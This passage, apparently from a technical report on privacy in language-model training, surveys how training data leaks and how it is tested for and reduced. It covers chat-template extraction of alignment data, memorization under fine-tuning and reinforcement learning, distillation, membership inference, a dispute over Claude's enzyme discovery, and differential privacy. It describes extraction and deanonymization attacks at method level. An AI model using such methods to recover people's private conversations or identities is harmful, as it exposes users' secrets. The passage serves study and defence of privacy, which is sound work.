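Barbero and colleagues made the most extensive attempt to extract alignment data. They prompted OLMo 2 13B a million times with only the markers that open a user's turn, so that the model wrote a user's question and then an answer. They then searched the supervised training examples for the closest match to each output.

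The researchers matched texts by meaning, using an embedding model, which converts texts with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers. After reading sample pairs at different scores, they set the threshold for memorization at 0.95, where 1 is the closest possible match. One generated multiple-choice problem had the same question, correct answer and explanation as a training example but different wrong options. It scored 0.986 by meaning but only 0.699 by character matching, well below that method's usual threshold of 0.9. Character matching found almost no memorization in 100,000 outputs, and the researchers estimate conservatively that it undercounts by a factor of at least ten.

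The model reproduced some training examples much more readily than others. It was more likely to reproduce an example if similar ones had appeared earlier in training, or if the dataset contained several versions of the same problem.

The extracted text was also useful for training. The researchers filtered it with another model, Gemini 2.5, and used about 930,000 examples to fine-tune the base version of OLMo 2 7B. On most of eight benchmarks, the resulting model scored about as well as one fine-tuned on the original data. It was clearly worse at following instructions, scoring 50.3 percent compared with 66.2 percent.

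The researchers tested Open-Reasoner-Zero, a model trained by reinforcement learning to solve mathematics problems and rewarded for correct answers. Among 100,000 outputs, they found some training questions word for word. This was surprising because the training rewards the model for solving a question, not for writing it. Many training questions were also more probable under the trained model than under its base version, in some cases rising from about 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵. The researchers then trained a base model by reinforcement learning, extracted 57,000 problems from it, and used them to train a fresh copy of the same base model. The new model performed about as well as the first on four mathematics benchmarks.

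The attack requires control of the chat template. Someone who has downloaded a model can write the marker that opens the user's turn and let the model continue as the user. A commercial service inserts the markers itself and treats whatever the customer types as the content of the user's turn. Barbero and colleagues think that an attacker might be able to imitate the markers, but they tested only open models. The result therefore matters most to a developer that plans to release its weights or fears their theft.

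### Whether a close paraphrase gives away a secret

A close paraphrase of a generic mathematics problem arguably discloses nothing confidential, and it may not even come from memory. Textbook problems resemble each other, so a search through 939,000 examples will often find a close match for a newly invented problem. Even outputs that began with only a general start-of-text marker had an average similarity of 0.857, compared with 0.892 for those that began with the chat template. To find out how many matches above 0.95 come from memorization, testers would have to run the same search on outputs from a model that had never seen the examples.

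The retraining experiments do not resolve this objection, because a model that has learned to write good exercises can produce useful new ones without remembering those it was trained on. The word-for-word questions from Open-Reasoner-Zero are stronger evidence, although public mathematics problems may also have been in the base model's pretraining data. The rise in probability suggests that reinforcement learning contributed something, but similar questions outside the training set might also have become more probable.

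The objection is much weaker for commercial secrets. A developer may have spent heavily on finding the prompts that improve its model, and a competitor doesn't need the exact wording to benefit from them. The experiments support the claim that someone can extract much of the value of the alignment data from an open model, but they don't show that someone can extract users' conversations.

Matching by meaning can detect a paraphrase of a private conversation that an exact-match test would miss, such as one that preserves the man's disease, his brother's refusal and the secret he keeps from his employer. But it might also give a high score to output with a different telephone number or diagnosis, just as it did when the options in the multiple-choice problem were changed. A tester should therefore list the sensitive facts in each conversation, check whether they occur together in the output,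 and do the same for comparable conversations that the model was never trained on.

### Comparing training methods

Besides using a conversation for supervised fine-tuning, a developer can have people compare possible replies and train a separate reward model to predict their preferences. The reward model then scores the chatbot's replies during reinforcement learning. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the chatbot directly to favor the preferred reply over the rejected one.

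Pappu, Porter and colleagues (2024) compared these routes in *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion*, using synthetic Python programs, some containing invented file paths with people's names. They counted an example as memorized only if the model reproduced it nearly word for word and a control model that had not trained on it did not. For direct preference learning, they tested identity preference optimization (IPO), a close relative of DPO.

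| Use of the examples | Programs memorized | File paths reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 17.6% | 50% |
| Reward model, then reinforcement learning | 0.9% | 0% |
| Direct preference learning (IPO) | 18.2% | 0.6% |

The reward model leaks little because it gives the chatbot only a score for each reply, and a score carries very little information about any one training example. Direct preference learning and supervised fine-tuning both adjust the probabilities of the example's actual words. The comparison of the three methods is rough because the researchers used Gemma 2B for IPO and Gemini Nano for the other two. The low figure for file paths also shows that direct preference learning doesn't expose every kind of content equally. *Exposing Privacy Gaps* (2024) gives theoretical reasons to expect DPO itself to reveal more about which preference data it used than a common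 form of reinforcement learning does.

Models may also memorize the prompts used in reinforcement learning. Pappu and colleagues found that fewer than 0.5 percent of prompts were memorized after 70 passes, and fewer than one percent in further tests with larger models and ordinary language. Exact matching may miss subtler traces of training. *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (2025) reports that training on a prompt can detectably change how a model responds to it, although this signal is less reliable for problems the model had already mastered.

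Reinforcement learning doesn't reliably remove what a model memorized earlier. Of 319 programs that a model had memorized in supervised fine-tuning, between 43 and 47 percent remained memorized after reinforcement learning. The share of file paths it reproduced stayed at 54.8 percent when the developer most tightly restricted how far the model could move from its starting point, and fell to 12.6 percent under the loosest restriction.

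Like the fine-tuning that brought back passages from books, reinforcement learning can make memorized text easier to extract. In *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026) rewarded models for answering factual questions that contained no private information. Before and after this training, they asked the models for the email addresses of 200 people in the Enron emails, leaving out addresses that followed an obvious pattern. DeepSeek-V3.1's success rate rose from 15.5 to 37 percent. In a control test, the training did not lead models to produce addresses for invented employees. DeepSeek's refusal rate did not change, so a test of refusals would have missed the problem. The researchers report the best result from each training run, so the typical increase may be smaller.

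The two studies rewarded models for different things. Training a model to recall obscure facts plausibly also helps it recall addresses, while training it to write code that users like does not. A low extraction rate midway through training is therefore poor evidence about the finished model's rate. *Sleeping Secrets* (2026) likewise warns that a low rate of direct recovery does not mean the data has been deleted. Developers should repeat their leakage tests after the last stage of training and after any later update.

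None of these experiments used live feedback from chatbot users, although companies often collect preference data that way. Pappu and colleagues suggest putting sensitive user data into the reward model because so little of it reaches the chatbot. Based on their results, a contractor's rating of the man's conversation would be much safer in the reward model's training data than a corrected reply in supervised fine-tuning. But the reward model would still have been trained on the conversation, so the developer must protect its weights and consider it when deciding how to handle deleted chats.

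### Leakage through distillation

Confidential text can also pass from one model to another. In distillation, a "student" model, usually a smaller one, learns to imitate a "teacher". If the teacher has memorized the man's story and repeats it in text the developer collects for the student, the student trains on the story even if the original chat is not in its training data. Distillation can also use the teacher's probabilities for each token, which contain more information than the text alone.

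The evidence so far suggests that student models inherit only a little of what their teachers memorize. In *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 12-billion-parameter teacher on a million web passages, then trained a 1.4-billion-parameter student to match the teacher's probabilities on the same passages. The student memorized 0.07 percent of them, compared with 0.17 percent for a model of the same size fine-tuned in the ordinary way. Ordinary fine-tuning pushes a small model to assign high probability to the exact next word even when it cannot predict that word, whereas the student can remain uncertain.

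The teacher had memorized 1,955 passages that the ordinary small model had not, and the student reproduced 18 of them. A student trained on text written by the teacher, instead of on the teacher's probabilities, reproduced 50 such passages. This second method resembles what an outside company can do with a commercial model that returns only text. Most of what either student memorized was repetitive, easily compressed text, which is less likely to contain secrets.

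These figures do not isolate what passes through the teacher, because the first student trained on the original passages and the second on continuations of their opening words. A company distilling someone else's model would not normally have those openings, but with an open model it could use the chat template to generate prompts resembling the training data. Results also vary by task. Borkar and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Dankers and Raunak that student models in machine translation typically did inherit what their teachers had memorized.

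A student may also reveal whose records went into its training without reproducing them. *Leaky Students* (2026) shows this for a form of distillation in which the teacher corrects the student's own attempts, even when the attacker sees only text. A developer therefore can't assume that data is free of confidential content just because a model generated it. If the man deletes his conversation, its contents could remain in students of the original model, including some that other companies trained.

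## Testing whether a particular record was used in training

In membership inference, the tester already has the record and wants to know whether the model was trained on it. If the man with Huntington's disease had opted out of training, he might use such a test to find out whether the developer had respected his choice. An auditor could check the same thing for thousands of users, and a developer could check whether it had removed a deleted chat from a model. The tests can work well on fine-tuned models, but even the strongest have done only modestly better than guessing on pretrained models, and they require access that an ordinary user lacks.

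### The likelihood-ratio attack

The simplest test is to measure the model's loss on the record, because training on a text lowers the loss. But any good model also has a low loss on a pancake recipe it never trained on. The tester therefore needs to know what loss to expect with and without the record in the training data.

In the likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA), the tester trains many comparison models, called reference models. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, started with a collection of texts twice the size of one training set and trained each reference model on a random half, so each text was in the training data of about half the models. For each text, they computed every reference model's loss, giving one distribution of losses for the models trained on it and another for the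 rest. They then computed the target model's loss on the text and divided the likelihood of that loss under the first distribution by its likelihood under the second. A ratio above 1 is evidence that the target model was trained on the text.

Suppose the loss on the man's conversation averages 2.9 in reference models that trained on it and 3.0 in those that did not, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in both groups. The target model's loss is 2.85. If the losses follow a bell curve, this value is about 2.7 times as likely for a model that trained on the conversation as for one that did not. That is weak evidence, because the two distributions overlap so much.

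The European Data Protection Board asks for this comparison, but it is very expensive. Hayes and colleagues used 128 reference models for most of their attacks, since doubling to 256 improved the result by only 0.2 percent. They trained more than 4,000 models across all their experiments, the largest on over 20 billion tokens. A developer could not train so many reference models for a commercial model that costs many millions of dollars to train once.

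### Why the false-positive rate matters

Researchers often summarize a test by its AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen member gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. AUC averages over every possible cutoff, including lenient ones that would wrongly flag half of the non-members and so couldn't support an accusation that a developer broke a promise.

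A more informative measure is the share of members a test finds when its cutoff is set to wrongly flag, for example, 1 percent of non-members. This measure and AUC can rank tests differently. *What Hard Tokens Reveal* (Jawad, Xiao and Wu, 2026) compared several tests on a small model fine-tuned on clinical notes. One test had an AUC of 0.76 and another had 0.73, but at a false-positive rate of 1 percent, the first found 5.4 percent of the members and the second found 18.9 percent.

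### Results on pretrained models

Hayes and colleagues attacked models built like GPT-2, with between 10 million and one billion parameters. Each model was trained in a single pass over web text, with about 20 tokens per parameter, a common ratio for using computing power efficiently. LiRA beat random guessing at every size, but its highest AUC was only 0.699, on a model with 85 million parameters. On the largest model, its AUC was 0.553.

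Larger models were consistently more exposed when the researchers trained every model on the same 8.3 million examples, but there was no steady trend when the training data grew in proportion to model size.

Repetition made training records easier to detect. For a model with 140 million parameters, the AUC rose from 0.573 after one pass over the data to 0.797 after ten. Post-training often makes several passes over the same conversations, so they may be easier to detect than the single-pass results suggest. The improvement did not extend to the strictest cutoffs, where later passes sometimes produced fewer true positives.

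Retraining the target model on the same examples in a different order could change a text's classification from "member" to "non-member". The most confident classifications were also often wrong. Of the 1,000 texts with the highest scores, 287 were non-members. Half of all the candidates were non-members, so random selection would have included about 500.

These models are far smaller than commercial ones, so the exact figures may not carry over. But the researchers knew exactly how the target model was trained and could train 128 close copies of it, advantages that no outsider would have against a commercial model. An outsider using a test that takes less compute should expect to do worse in the same setting.

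### Benchmarks that measured something else

Several earlier studies reported AUCs of about 0.8 for tests that need much less compute. These studies used texts from before a model's training cutoff as members and later texts as non-members, so the two groups differed in date as well as membership. A test could score well by picking up names and events from recent news. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine, 2025) cites earlier work in which a classifier that only counted words, without using the model, separated members from non-members almost perfectly on such benchmarks. When other researchers drew members and non-members from the same source, most tests did little better than guessing.

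Differences in style cause the same problem. If an auditor compared users' chats with posts from a patients' forum, the test might detect only the difference between a chat and a post.

This mistake is hard to avoid even for researchers who know about it. In *G-Drift MIA*, Ranjan, Grover and colleagues (2026) propose a test for a company auditing its own model or a regulator with full access to the weights. The tester adjusts the weights slightly to make the model worse at predicting the record, then measures how the model's internal activity changes. They criticize earlier benchmarks for date differences between members and non-members, but their own non-members are questions about later events and questions paired with wrong answers. A model that knows the capital of France will probably respond differently to a wrong answer even if it never trained on that question. They also describe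 memorized examples as changing less than others in one passage and more in another, so the paper provides little support for the method.

A developer can avoid the problem by using randomly held-out conversations as non-members. A user who plans ahead can do something similar by generating 1,000 random codes, mentioning one chosen at random in a chat, and later ranking all 1,000 by the probability the model assigns them. If the model never trained on the chat, the chosen code has only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of ranking first. This is a canary test with a single canary. It requires access to token probabilities, and a code mentioned only once may leave no detectable trace.

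### Results on fine-tuned models

Fine-tuned models are easier to test because their training sets are smaller, and because the tester may have a copy of the model from before fine-tuning. Jawad and colleagues need only the fine-tuned model and this earlier copy. They run the record through both and select the 20 to 30 tokens that the fine-tuned model predicts worst. Easier tokens are less useful because both models already predict them well. The score is the share of the selected tokens to which the fine-tuned model gives a higher probability than the earlier copy does.

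The researchers fine-tuned each model for one pass on half of a dataset and used the other half as non-members. They used two public medical datasets, one of which, Asclepius, consists of synthetic notes:

| Model | Clinical notes: AUC | Clinical notes: members found at 1% false positives | Asclepius: AUC | Asclepius: members found at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 0.87 | 42.5% | 0.73 | 8.2% |
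| Qwen-3-0.6B | 0.88 | 38.4% | 0.73 | 4.8% |
| GPT-2 | 0.70 | 5.2% | 0.57 | 1.8% |

The best of these results are much stronger than those for pretrained models. Even a test using loss alone, without a comparison model, found 31.5 percent of the members for LLaMA on the clinical notes. But the same method found about five times as many members in one medical dataset as in the other, so an auditor can't assume that a detection rate measured on one dataset will hold for another.

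The tester must see the probability the model assigns to every token in a text they supply. They also need a reference model that divides text into tokens the same way, since without one the test does little better than guessing. Someone who downloads an open medical model and its original version can meet both conditions, but a patient using a hospital's chatbot can meet neither. Differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one record can change a procedure's output, also caps how well any such test can do.

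### What a positive result means

How much a positive result means depends on how likely membership was before the test. If a share *s* of the candidates are members, the proportion of positive results that are correct is

*s* × TPR / (*s* × TPR + (1 − *s*) × FPR)

where TPR is the true-positive rate and FPR is the false-positive rate. Take the best result in the table, 42.5 percent true positives at 1 percent false positives. If half the candidates are members, a positive result is correct about 98 percent of the time. If one in 1,000 is a member, it is correct about 4 percent of the time. Out of 100,000 conversations, 100 would be members, and the test would flag about 43 of them along with 999 of the others. With the GPT-2 result for the same notes, the figures are 84 percent and 0.5 percent.

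A stricter cutoff would reduce false positives but also miss more members. If one candidate in 1,000 is a member and the test still finds 42.5 percent of members, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.04 percent for half of the positive results to be correct.

In experiments, usually half the candidate records come from the training data, but in real cases that proportion varies. If the man's setting allowed training, his record was already fairly likely to have been used, and the test adds little. If he opted out and the developer normally respects that choice, a positive result is probably a false alarm, even though users who opted out have the best reason to run the test.

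Negative results are also weak evidence, because even this test misses more than half of the records that were used in training. If a record had a 50 percent chance of having been used, a negative result lowers that chance only to about 37 percent. A developer therefore can't show that it left a conversation out of training just by getting a negative result for that conversation.

Auditors can learn much more by testing many records at once. Suppose an auditor tests 10,000 conversations from users who opted out of training. If the developer used none of them, a test with a 1 percent false-positive rate flags about 100. If the developer used 500 of them, the test flags about 308, far more than chance would explain. The auditor would then have good evidence that the developer broke its promise, but would not know which users' conversations the developer used. This calculation is reliable only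 if the auditor has confirmed the false-positive rate on comparable conversations that the model never saw.

### Membership scores as a tool for extraction

An attacker may have several guesses at someone's secret and want to know which one came from the training data. Al Sahili and colleagues studied whether membership scores help with this. They gave the model GPT-Neo 1.3B the first 50 tokens of 1,000 training passages, generated 20 continuations of each, and ranked the continuations using 11 scores. Ranking by plain probability put the exact training text first for 50.8 percent of passages, and the best membership score did so for 51.0 percent. The gains were just as small for models with up to seven billion parameters.

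The scores were more useful for deciding whether the top-ranked guess was right. Plain probability separated correct guesses from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.826, and a score that compares the probability of the continuation with and without its opening reached 0.879. At a cutoff that accepted 5 percent of the wrong guesses, the comparison score accepted 40.9 percent of the correct ones and plain probability accepted 37.2 percent. The benchmark passages were designed to be fairly easy to extract, so a real attacker would probably start with more wrong guesses.

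The researchers also fine-tuned two small models on Enron emails and had them complete phone numbers from the preceding text. The models correctly completed 33.5 and 44.8 percent of the numbers in emails that appeared once in the fine-tuning data, and 73.6 and 94.4 percent of those in emails repeated five times. The Enron emails have been public for years, so the models may have memorized some of the numbers before fine-tuning. Plain probability distinguished correct numbers from wrong ones with an AUC of about 0.91 for both models. An attacker who can see token probabilities can therefore judge fairly well whether a guess is correct without having the true record.

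Membership scores can also guide text generation. *LLMs Leak Training Data Beyond Verbatim Memorization*, by Chen and Shokri, describes an attack that compares the target model with a reference model at every step and favors tokens that are unusually likely under the target. The attack recovered some ten-token endings that greedy decoding got wrong by one or two tokens.

A positive membership test does not mean that anyone can extract the text. Hayes and colleagues estimated how hard it would be to extract the 713 training records they had correctly identified. The easiest would take about 230,000 attempts for a 90 percent chance of success.

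### The dispute over Claude's enzyme discovery

In autumn 2026, a biologist questioned whether Claude had made a discovery independently or had drawn on unpublished work that his team had shared with it. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced that Claude had found an enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defense system behind modern gene editing, and said that the company's scientists had given "only high-level direction". According to *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* (Bassi, 2026), the search used about 950 Claude agents and a huge DNA database, and the company does not know what the enzymes do.

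Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, had been studying the system for four years. Anadolu Ajansı's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemini 4 yıldır çalışan biyolog* (2026) reports that his team had often used Claude and given it important findings, and that he suspected the discovery had benefited from them. *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026) reports that he called the discovery "essentially the same finding" as his team's unpublished work. But he did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

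Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on user transcripts and that its biology team could not access them, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Taken literally, the statement about training is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's consumer terms, which allow training on chats if the user's setting permits it. Anthropic may have been referring only to the models used in the search, or only to the type of account the team had.

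A membership test could help establish whether Claude had trained on the team's chats. It could not show whether someone at Anthropic had read them, whether people had steered the search, or whether the agents had simply found a pattern that anyone could have found in the DNA data.

Only Anthropic could run a good test, because it has the weights, the token probabilities and earlier versions of the model. If the chats had been in the post-training data, it could compare the model before and after that stage, much as Jawad and colleagues did. It would also need similar text that Claude was not trained on. The team's private notes on the same enzymes might work, although notes and chats differ in style.

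A positive result would be evidence that Claude had trained on the team's words, but not that the agents had used them. It could also be a false positive, since published work on related enzymes might make the chats easier to predict. A negative result would settle even less, because the tests miss many records that were used in training and because Claude could have learned the finding from a paraphrase or summary.

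Anthropic has better ways to investigate. It could search its training data for the team's conversations, check its records of who opened them, and publish the instructions that its scientists gave the agents. It could also repeat the enzyme search with a model trained before the team first shared its findings. If that model found the same enzymes under the same instructions, Claude would not have needed the chats to make the discovery. If it didn't find them, that might just be because it is less capable.

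## Reducing leakage before and during training

Leakage and membership tests find problems only after training, when fixing them may mean training again. Developers can reduce the risk of leakage earlier by leaving conversations out, deleting duplicates, removing identifying details, or replacing real conversations with invented ones. They can also train with differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can change the model. It is the only one of these methods with a mathematical guarantee, but it also reduces the model's capability the most.

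### Leaving conversations out

Developers can keep a model from memorizing a conversation by leaving that conversation out of the training data. This requires no special technique, and overseers can still replay the conversation to test a new model.

Excluding a conversation from training also removes whatever the model would have learned from it. A developer that excludes every conversation about health protects the man with Huntington's disease, but it also loses the questions about doses that its model most needs to answer well.

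Exclusion fails when the same secret is also in data that wasn't excluded. The man may opt out after his earlier chats have already been used in training, or his wife may describe his illness from her own account. A filter that looks for medical terms will miss a chat in which he writes only about "what my father died of", so if a filter flags one of his chats, the developer should check his others too.

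### Removing duplicates

Models memorize repeated text much more readily, so deleting repeats is an easy next step. Deduplication programs search for identical stretches of text, and some also search for near matches. The survey *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that Lee and colleagues found up to 19.4 percent exact duplicates and 13.6 percent near duplicates in common training datasets. They then trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on a web dataset with and without its duplicates. When the models generated text without a prompt, those trained without duplicates produced about a tenth as much memorized text.

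Deduplicating the training data does little harm to a model's performance and, according to *Randomized Masked Finetuning* (2025), can even improve it. That paper also tests a variant that removes records with repeated email addresses, which detects when the same person appears in several different texts.

Programs that delete only exact copies miss reworded ones. *Merlin* (2026) cites a finding by Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye that near duplicates contribute about 0.8 times as much to memorization as exact ones. A developer can also reintroduce repetition by making several passes over the data or by sampling more from sources it considers good. Deduplication also doesn't protect a secret that appears only once.

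### Removing identifying details

De-identification software usually uses a model to label the names, places and organizations in a text, then deletes or replaces them. *RAT-Bench* (2026), which tests such tools, found that they may also remove harmless text. Tools built on large language models made fewer of these mistakes, and GPT-4.1 lowered the risk of re-identification more than the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B did.

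Removing every name may still leave the person recognizable. Suppose the man's chat shows that he is in his forties and lives in a region of a million people, 100 of whom have Huntington's disease. About 50 of them are men, and perhaps 12 of those are in their forties. Very few of the 12 will have a brother who refuses the test and an employer who doesn't know. A colleague or cousin could identify him from what they already know.

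A stranger can identify people in anonymized text by linking it to other sources. Narayanan and Shmatikov showed in 2006 that they could identify people in Netflix's released dataset of film ratings by comparing it with public ratings on IMDb. Language models now do much of this identification. *A Survey on Current Trends and Recent Advances in Text Anonymization* (2025) cites research in which models such as GPT-3.5 inferred identities from context that standard anonymization had left in the text. *AgentDoxx* (2026) studies agents that search the web for the person behind an anonymized text, and *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026) reports the re-identification of participants in an interview dataset that Anthropic published in December 2025.

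A developer that relies on de-identification should therefore publish both the share of identifiers that the software misses and the share of people whom an attacker can still recognize. If the software misses 1 percent of identifiers and each conversation contains five, about 49,000 in every million conversations will still contain at least one. Even if it misses none, an attacker may be able to recognize a large share of the people.

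A developer has to redact conversations before training on them, because a model trained on the originals can restore details missing from a redacted copy, as Wang and Asokan showed with email addresses.

### Rewriting conversations as synthetic data

A developer can instead have a language model write a new conversation that teaches the same lesson. The man might become a woman with epilepsy whose sister lives abroad, while the question about doubling a dose stays the same. *AgentDoxx* describes a method in which a simulated attacker tries to identify the writer, and the rewriting model uses the result to revise the text. Another method changes the text so that an attacker will draw false conclusions.

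Rewriting can make a training example wrong. For example, if it replaces one medicine with another, a safe answer may become dangerous. It can also leave in an unusual identifying detail that both the rewriting model and the simulated attacker missed.

Another approach is to fine-tune a model on the whole collection and have it generate similar text. Liu, Rosenblatt and colleagues (2026), in *ContinuousBench*, measured how much information passes through such synthetic text. They invented a world of fictional creatures, described it in about 200,000 records, and fine-tuned a generator on those records. They then trained a fresh model on the generator's output and asked it about the creatures. Most test questions were about facts found in about 200 records, but some were about facts found in only one.

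The four-billion-parameter model answered 0.9 percent of the single-record questions correctly before training, 2.1 percent after training on synthetic text, and 5 percent after training on the original records. Synthetic text reduced the leakage of one-off facts but probably did not eliminate it. The developer can guarantee a limit on leakage only by training the generator with differential privacy.

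### What differential privacy guarantees

Imagine two datasets, *D* and *D′*, that differ in one record. A randomized procedure *M*, such as a training program, is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible outcomes *O*,

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *O*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *O*] + δ

If epsilon (ε) is small, the procedure is almost as likely to produce any given model without the man's record as with it. Anything an attacker sees in the model is therefore weak evidence that the record was in the training data.

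When delta (δ) is zero, the evidence can multiply the odds by at most e^ε. If an attacker begins with a suspicion *s*, it can rise to at most

e^ε × *s* / (e^ε × *s* + 1 − *s*)

For an attacker who begins with a 1 percent suspicion that the man's chat was in the training data, the limits are:

| Epsilon | Highest possible suspicion afterwards |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6% |
| 1 | 2.7% |
| 2 | 6.9% |
| 4 | 35.5% |
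| 8 | 96.8% |

Differential privacy with an epsilon of 1 gives strong protection, while an epsilon of 8 could let an attacker become nearly certain whether a particular record was in the training data. Real attackers usually fall short of this limit, but a developer that counts on this is relying on the weakness of known attacks rather than on the guarantee.

Delta allows a small exception to the limit. Delta has to be tiny, because a procedure that published each record in full with probability delta would satisfy the definition even with an epsilon of zero. With a million records and a delta of one in a million, that procedure would publish one record on average.

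The guarantee holds whatever anyone later does with the model, provided they don't go back to the original data. As *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) points out, private training defends against an attacker who holds the weights, although most users see only the model's outputs. This is more protection than a closed service strictly needs, but unlike an output filter, it still works if the weights are stolen. It does not protect the stored logs or stop a contractor from reading them.

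### Training with clipping and noise

The standard method is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). Ordinary training computes a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change to the weights that would improve the model's predictions. DP-SGD changes the procedure as follows:

1. The program draws a random batch of examples and computes a separate gradient for each one.
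2. It clips each gradient. If a gradient is longer than a fixed limit *C*, the program shrinks it to length *C*, so no example can push the weights further than that.
3. It adds up the clipped gradients and adds random noise in proportion to *C*, so that nobody can tell whether one particular push was in the sum. It then divides by the batch size and updates the weights.
4. An accounting program tracks the privacy loss over all the steps and reports the total epsilon and delta.

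In symbols, for a batch of *B* examples with gradients *g*ᵢ, the update uses

(1/*B*) × [Σ *g*ᵢ × min(1, *C*/‖*g*ᵢ‖) + noise]

where the noise has a standard deviation of σ*C* in every coordinate. If *C* is 1 and the man's conversation produces a gradient of length 5, the program shrinks it to a fifth of its size. A larger σ hides him better but also blurs what the other examples have in common.

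Privacy accounting matters because training takes thousands of steps, and adding up the epsilon of each step would give a total far higher than the true privacy loss. Modern accounting methods track this loss more precisely and take into account that each example had only a small chance of being in any given batch.

Clipping each example's gradient separately slows training and uses a lot of memory. Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment*, found that DP-SGD, which clips gradients this way, took six times as long as ordinary training for a three-billion-parameter model and needed more than 80 gigabytes of memory on each processor.

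### Protection for a sequence, a conversation or a user

The definition protects one record, so what it means in practice depends on what the developer counts as a record. Google's VaultGemma, a language model trained entirely with differential privacy, protects each sequence of 1,024 tokens with an epsilon of at most 2. That unit made sense for its mixture of web pages, code and scientific articles, but it fits conversations badly. In the WildChat sample that *DP-RFT* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used, the average conversation had 2,799 tokens and would span at least three sequences.

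When a secret appears in several records, their epsilons add up. Leaving delta aside, if each sequence has an epsilon of 2, a conversation spread over three sequences has an epsilon of 6, and a 1 percent suspicion could rise to 80 percent instead of 6.9 percent. The same problem affects protection per conversation. If each conversation has an epsilon of 1 and the man mentions his illness in eight of them, the combined epsilon is 8.

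Protection per user treats everything one person wrote as a single record, and the developer clips that person's combined contribution. *VaultGemma*, Google's announcement of the model (Sinha and McKenna, 2025), recommends this where data clearly belongs to particular users, as chat logs do. It generally requires more noise than protecting single conversations, because one user can contribute much more text. It also can't fully protect a secret that several users reveal. If the man, his wife and his brother all discuss the disease with the chatbot, the secret is in three users' records.

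Deduplication is still useful before differentially private training because repeated text weakens the privacy guarantee. The technical report *VaultGemma* (2025) states that a document could enter the training mixture up to seven times and that the model's privacy guarantee treats repeated sequences as separate records. With an epsilon of 2 for each record, seven copies have a combined epsilon of 14, which offers practically no formal protection.

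### VaultGemma's results

VaultGemma has one billion parameters and used the same 13-trillion-token dataset as Google's earlier Gemma 2 27B. Its delta is at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Google ran the usual extraction test on about a million training passages, giving the model 50 tokens from each and checking whether it produced the next 50. VaultGemma never did, exactly or with up to 10 percent of the text changed. Every Gemma model trained without differential privacy showed some memorization on this kind of test.

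The result is encouraging, but this test can miss text that a model produces only occasionally. For any secret confined to one sequence, the formal guarantee is stronger evidence of protection because it does not depend on which prompts Google tried.

The loss of capability was large. The table gives scores in percent on three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
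| ARC-E (easy science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Google describes VaultGemma as comparable to models trained without differential privacy about five years earlier. On HellaSwag it did clearly worse than GPT-2, which came out in 2019. Gemma 3 also benefits from newer training methods, so differential privacy does not account for the whole gap between it and VaultGemma.

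In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) compare VaultGemma with Gemma 2 2B, which was trained on the same data mixture but is twice as large. They had each model write encyclopedia articles on scientific topics and checked the claims against Wikipedia. VaultGemma's articles were 39.5 percent accurate and Gemma 2's were 50.3 percent accurate. GPT-2 scored 39.1 percent, although Wikipedia's articles on these topics did not exist when it was trained.

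VaultGemma does not appear to have had a larger successor. In June 2026, *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (Sinha, McKenna and colleagues, 2026) presented the software behind VaultGemma as a tool for companies that want to fine-tune models privately on their own data.

### Private fine-tuning and private synthetic text

A developer can pretrain a model normally and apply differential privacy only when fine-tuning on users' conversations. The VaultGemma report warns that this can create a false sense of security, because any secrets in the pretraining data remain unprotected. But if the conversations enter only in post-training, private fine-tuning covers them and takes much less compute than private pretraining.

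Private fine-tuning can still prevent the model from learning new facts. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, including 124 about AI, mostly on products and models that did not exist when GPT-J was trained. Before fine-tuning, 32.9 percent of the model's claims about these topics were correct. Ordinary fine-tuning raised this to 37.7 percent, while private fine-tuning gave 33.8 percent at an epsilon of 16 and 31.6 percent at 8. At the stricter setting of 8, the model had apparently learned nothing useful about the new topics. When it lacked a fact, it often made one up.

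*ContinuousBench* shows a much larger loss, even for facts that hundreds of records support. Alongside the invented creatures, Liu and colleagues used recent news stories. The table shows how many questions a four-billion-parameter model answered correctly:

| Training data | Creatures | News |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1% | 14.1% |
| Original records | 96.4% | 70.4% |
| Synthetic text without privacy | 92.5% | 65.5% |
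| Synthetic text, epsilon 100 | 13.7% | 20.6% |
| Synthetic text, epsilon 10 | 3.9% | 5.8% |

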